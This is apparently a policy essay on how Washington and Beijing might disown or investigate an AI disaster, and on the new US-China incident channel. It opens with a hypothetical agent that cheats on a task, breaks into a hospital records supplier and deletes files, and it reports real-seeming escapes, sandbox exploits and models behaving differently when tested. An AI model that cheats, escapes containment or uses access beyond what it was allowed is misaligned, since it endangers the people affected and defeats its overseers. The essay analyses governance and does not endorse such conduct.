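Suppose a laboratory tests an AI agent on a task it cannot complete. The agent looks for a way to cheat, gets onto the internet and breaks into a company that manages patient records for 60 hospitals in one region of a third country. It deletes files there to make room for its own work. The hospitals go without records and drug orders for nine days, and patients die. The case has two versions, which differ only in whether the laboratory is American or Chinese.

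A much milder AI incident has already happened. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached anyone's individual records.

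Each government could offer all four defenses of its own country's AI.

| Defense | Beijing, after the American failure | Washington, after the Chinese failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | "They had loosened the safeguards for a test. Nobody's safety checks cover a model in that state." | "Our testers had already rated that company's models unsafe. The checks worked." |
| Relevance | "This comes of racing for superintelligence behind closed doors. Our models are open, and the state inspects them." | "This comes of a system that hides bad news and releases models nobody can recall." |
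| Compliance | "The staff ignored alarms. Ours follow the rules." | "The company copied an American model and left out the safeguards." |
| Redemption | "We have already issued stricter guidelines for agents." | "American laboratories fixed this after July 2026." |

Beijing's explanation would be true but would prove very little, because developers deliberately loosen a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be. If Chinese laboratories run such tests, their safety checks have the same gap. Washington could cite real evidence, since DeepSeek's models have done poorly in Commerce Department tests. But those tests covered misuse and hijacking, and would not have predicted an agent that broke into a hospital supplier unprompted.

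Beijing's claim about state inspection fails because the inspection can come too late. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how China's internet regulator oversees security assessments of AI models before companies deploy them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major laboratories to evaluate their models at the same stage. An agent that escapes during development could cause damage before either country's check takes place.

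Washington would have a better case if it blamed Chinese secrecy. A Chinese laboratory might hide a near miss that an American one would publish, and other developers would never learn from it. Secrecy could explain why a fault lasted, as it did with the RBMK reactor, but not why the agent cheated. American officials also couldn't say that China has no rules. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, calls Chinese AI regulation burdensome and argues that lawmakers in Washington can no longer use China as an excuse for inaction.

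If Beijing blamed a foreign AI disaster on a failure to follow the rules, it would probably have the facts right, because investigators nearly always find that somebody missed an alarm, as people at OpenAI did before the July break-in. But Beijing would also need some evidence that Chinese staff would have noticed sooner.

The redemption defenses are the easiest to check. China did publish a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, but guidelines do not show that any laboratory has cut its test machines off from the internet. Repairs at OpenAI are also not evidence that other American companies have made the same ones. Either government could make a credible redemption defense by sending inspectors to its own laboratories and publishing what they found.

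### Why blame would come easily

After Chernobyl, Western officials could point to a real engineering difference, and American and Chinese officials can point to one now. The leading American models are mostly closed, while many of the leading Chinese ones are open-weight. American officials can truthfully say that nobody can recall an open model once it is released, and their Chinese counterparts that outsiders cannot inspect a closed one. Neither fact explains why the agent broke out, but either sounds technical enough to deflect questions about the cause.

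China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has already used this difference. According to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he said in a Newsweek interview published on 30 September that a Chinese open-weight model "came to the rescue" when a model escaped in the United States in July, and concluded that openness "does not create insecurity". China could cite this statement if the next escape were American, but it would be embarrassing if the escape involved an open Chinese model.

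The cause would also be open to dispute for longer than that of a reactor accident. Reactor physicists in Moscow and Washington used the same equations, and the IAEA gave them somewhere to meet. AI researchers do not yet agree on how to describe what an agent is doing when it cheats. After the July break-in, Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 warned, in remarks that ChinaTalk translated, that people can now easily use AI to write a technical analysis that is full of jargon, looks professional and is wrong. He wanted companies to separate confirmed facts from speculation when they disclose an incident. After a disaster that killed patients, people in both countries could find a convincing false explanation within hours, and some of those explanations would blame the rival.

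If the hospitals were in China or the United States instead of a third country, officials might not treat the event as an accident. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported a September warning from American and Chinese security experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, or launching a military cyber operation, could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, likewise says that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily be mistaken for deliberate escalation.

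Hospitals are less sensitive than nuclear command, and officials would have more time. But calling the event an attack would disown it most completely, because a country would have nothing to learn from an attack about how its own agents behave.

### Why it may be harder than with reactors

The leading American and Chinese models have no design difference as large as the one between Chernobyl's graphite-moderated reactor and the water-moderated reactors common in the West. Developers in both countries train large neural networks on text and then reward them for completing tasks, which can also teach an agent to take shortcuts. Similar faults have appeared in both countries' models. Thorbecke reports that, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. She also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by the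 company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that describes agents' behavior as "untrustworthy".

The best American and Chinese models are close on one measure, which would make it harder for a Chinese official to argue that Chinese models are too far behind to do such things. In a commentary for the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a scale based on which of two answers people prefer. With that lead, people prefer the American model's answer about 55 percent of the time. These preferences are a poor measure of hacking ability, so the gap in hacking could be wider.

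Wang also gives figures for traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. American models handled 76 percent of it in September 2025, but a year later Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones. The service attracts developers looking for cheap models, so it overstates China's share of all AI use. Still, a great many products outside China plainly use Chinese models. This makes a third version of the hospital disaster possible, in which an American start-up builds its agent on a Chinese open-weight model. Beijing could blame the start-up and Washington could blame the model, and both would be partly right.

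The Trump administration has made its own position more awkward by alleging that Chinese companies copy American models. On 8 September, according to Wang, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. If the agent that disabled the hospitals came from one of the six, officials could not easily call it foreign. They could answer that the company had copied the American model's abilities but not its safeguards, as in the table. That may well be right, but it implies that the American original would have stopped where the copy did not. An American laboratory could test this in an afternoon or two, and an administration that made the argument without asking for the test would be disowning the disaster.

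### Blaming the rival while being careful at home

A government can blame its rival and still tighten its own rules. China may have had commercial reasons for being the first to ground the 737 MAX, but doing so still protected Chinese passengers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called Chinese models "dangerous" in an interview on 20 November, the day after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xie also combined criticism with a call for cooperation, saying in his interview that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together.

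Blaming a rival's recklessness is a problem because it usually comes with a call to stay ahead of the rival. Bessent said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" that worried Americans, though he acknowledged a need for balance. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to an alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a disaster abroad shows that a rival is reckless, and the answer to recklessness is to stay ahead, then each disaster becomes a reason to move faster at home. Nuclear officials in 1986 used Chernobyl to defend the reactors they had, but did not generally argue that it obliged them to build new ones faster.

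Officials' statements about the other country are therefore a poor guide to whether they have learned anything. A better guide is whether they have made their own companies do something expensive or time-consuming.

### Would a disaster bring the two governments together?

Some analysts expect danger to push the American and Chinese governments to cooperate. An expert named Teng told China Daily that cooperation on shared risks "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection", and compared it to Washington and Moscow reducing nuclear risks during the Cold War. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Elmgren and Koh think an arrangement is most likely to last if both governments feel about equally threatened, because neither can then use it to extract concessions. They saw signs of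 this in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington and China's national emergency plan had begun to list AI incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was, according to an article in Lawfare.

Wang sees a smaller case of the same thing in 2026. CNN reported the near-interception of the Chinese ship on 18 September, American and Chinese negotiators met in New York on 20 September, and the two governments announced their incident channel within a week. Wang concedes that neither government has linked these events. CNN's report may have added some urgency, but it cannot have started the process, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue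 on AI* (2026).

The record of crises between the United States and China is much less encouraging. According to War on the Rocks, the two countries announced their first direct line between presidents in April 1998. A year later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline went unanswered both times. Thorbecke writes that Beijing also declined a call from the Pentagon during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

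The Cuban crisis threatened to kill people in both the United States and the Soviet Union. In Belgrade and near Hainan, China was the injured party and its leaders were angry, so talking would have looked like weakness. An AI disaster could resemble either case. An agent that spread through American and Chinese banks would be more like Cuba, while an American agent that shut down Chinese hospitals would be more like Belgrade. If the hospitals were in a third country, neither government would be in danger or mourning its own citizens, and each would have very little to lose by blaming the other.

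Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, favors talks between China and America. But he recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that the two governments took more than a year to agree on one simple statement, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. So they are unlikely to agree on what caused a disaster while it is still in the news.

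### The incident channel

Each government's summary of the summit describes the channel announced in September in one sentence, and the two sentences match except for one term. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident with its own models.

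The public statements give few other details. EconoTimes noted in mid-November that they left out who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report and what anyone should do after an alert. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks it is better judged as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals a little more transparent to each other.

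Chinese commentators have been asking for more detail. Wang says that the governments had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian, the same state-television channel that had diagnosed an "American disease" in August, set out an agenda for the next round of talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: what counts as a severe loss of control, which incidents governments must report, how soon, and what happens if a government fails to report. The article argued that reports are needed to build up a collection of cases, which is in turn needed to understand how the risks develop. American utilities accepted the same argument for sharing near misses after Three Mile Island.

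The next round of talks was due in November. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither the Chinese summary nor Bessent's account. On 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still described the talks as scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have announced a result by early December.

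Even a well-run channel would do little to settle what caused a disaster, and its advocates don't want it to. Elmgren and Koh would limit it to technical facts about incidents that urgently endanger life or property, and exclude attribution and intelligence. Otherwise, each alert could start an argument about fault, and governments would stop sending alerts.

Its main advantage would be speed. The existing line between the two defense ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. A prompt message from Beijing that a Chinese company's agent was loose could stop Washington from mistaking the agent's actions for a deliberate attack. The message would also leave a dated record, making it harder for the sender to change its story later.

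### Who would establish the cause?

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Elmgren propose something closer to a joint investigation. They want a standing body that agrees on definitions, exchanges information and holds a "consultation and review" after each incident. They model it on the talks the two countries' militaries have held since 1998 about encounters at sea. Such a review would let each side question the other's account, but it would not give investigators a right to see the evidence.

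The accuracy of the international reports on Chernobyl depended on their evidence. The IAEA's 1986 report relied on Soviet presentations, and INSAG-7 corrected it after Steinberg's commission had worked from the instrument records. A joint investigation of an AI disaster by two governments could repeat the mistake of 1986 if it relied only on presentations by the company responsible.

Handing over the raw records would be hard for both sides. Transcripts of an agent breaking into a hospital supplier contain working attack methods that neither government would want its rival to have. Sullivan also notes that competing private companies develop AI in the United States, so more people have to agree to any arrangement than in arms control.

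The July break-in suggests a more practical route. Investigators from two American groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined an American company and had full transcripts to work from. Their report appeared about five weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, and both were also published in Chinese. INSAG-7 came out more than six years after the Chernobyl accident, long after Western governments had made up their minds about it. Both corrections are more believable because they find fault with the investigators' own side. If officials in Washington read it, a Chinese report that blamed a Chinese laboratory would be just as hard for them to dismiss.

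The translations clearly helped. Science and Technology Daily drew on both reports within three days. But five weeks later Ambassador Xie was still telling the more flattering story of a Chinese rescue, although neither report gave any sign that a Chinese model had done much to stop the attack. Bilingual reports can quickly reach engineers and journalists in the other country, but politicians can still ignore them.

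AI investigators can also run experiments that Steinberg could not. Nobody could rerun Chernobyl with a different crew, but a laboratory can give a copy of the same model the same task in a copy of the same environment and see how often it breaks out. It can then run the same test on its own model, much as the amateur in Downer's example could take the thermometer to the beach. The relevance defense has real support if the home model never cheats in a thousand attempts, but it fails if the home model cheats as often as the foreign one.

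The test would be imperfect, because a model can behave differently from one run to the next and may act more carefully if it detects a test. Americans could also freely run an open-weight Chinese model, while Chinese investigators would need permission to run a closed American prototype. So after an American disaster, Beijing would have a better excuse for not knowing whether Chinese models do the same.

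### What would change this expectation

It would be a bad sign if either government's first official statement blamed the other's political system before anyone had published a transcript. The American nuclear industry did the same within three days of Chernobyl. An unanswered call on the new channel would be another bad sign, although outsiders might not hear of it. A third would be a government responding to its rival's disaster by loosening its own rules to stay ahead.

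A shared definition of a reportable incident would lower the expectation somewhat, and Trump and Xi have another chance to support one at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An admission by a Chinese company or regulator about a Chinese agent would lower it more. The Kimi K3 finding came from an American firm, so it is weak evidence of whether China would disclose such a finding itself.

The best evidence against disowning would be a routine administrative order. Suppose an agent from the rival's laboratory disables the hospitals, and within a month the other government orders its own developers to test their models under the same conditions and publish the results. That order would be evidence that officials thought their own country's models might fail in the same way, even if they loudly blamed the rival.
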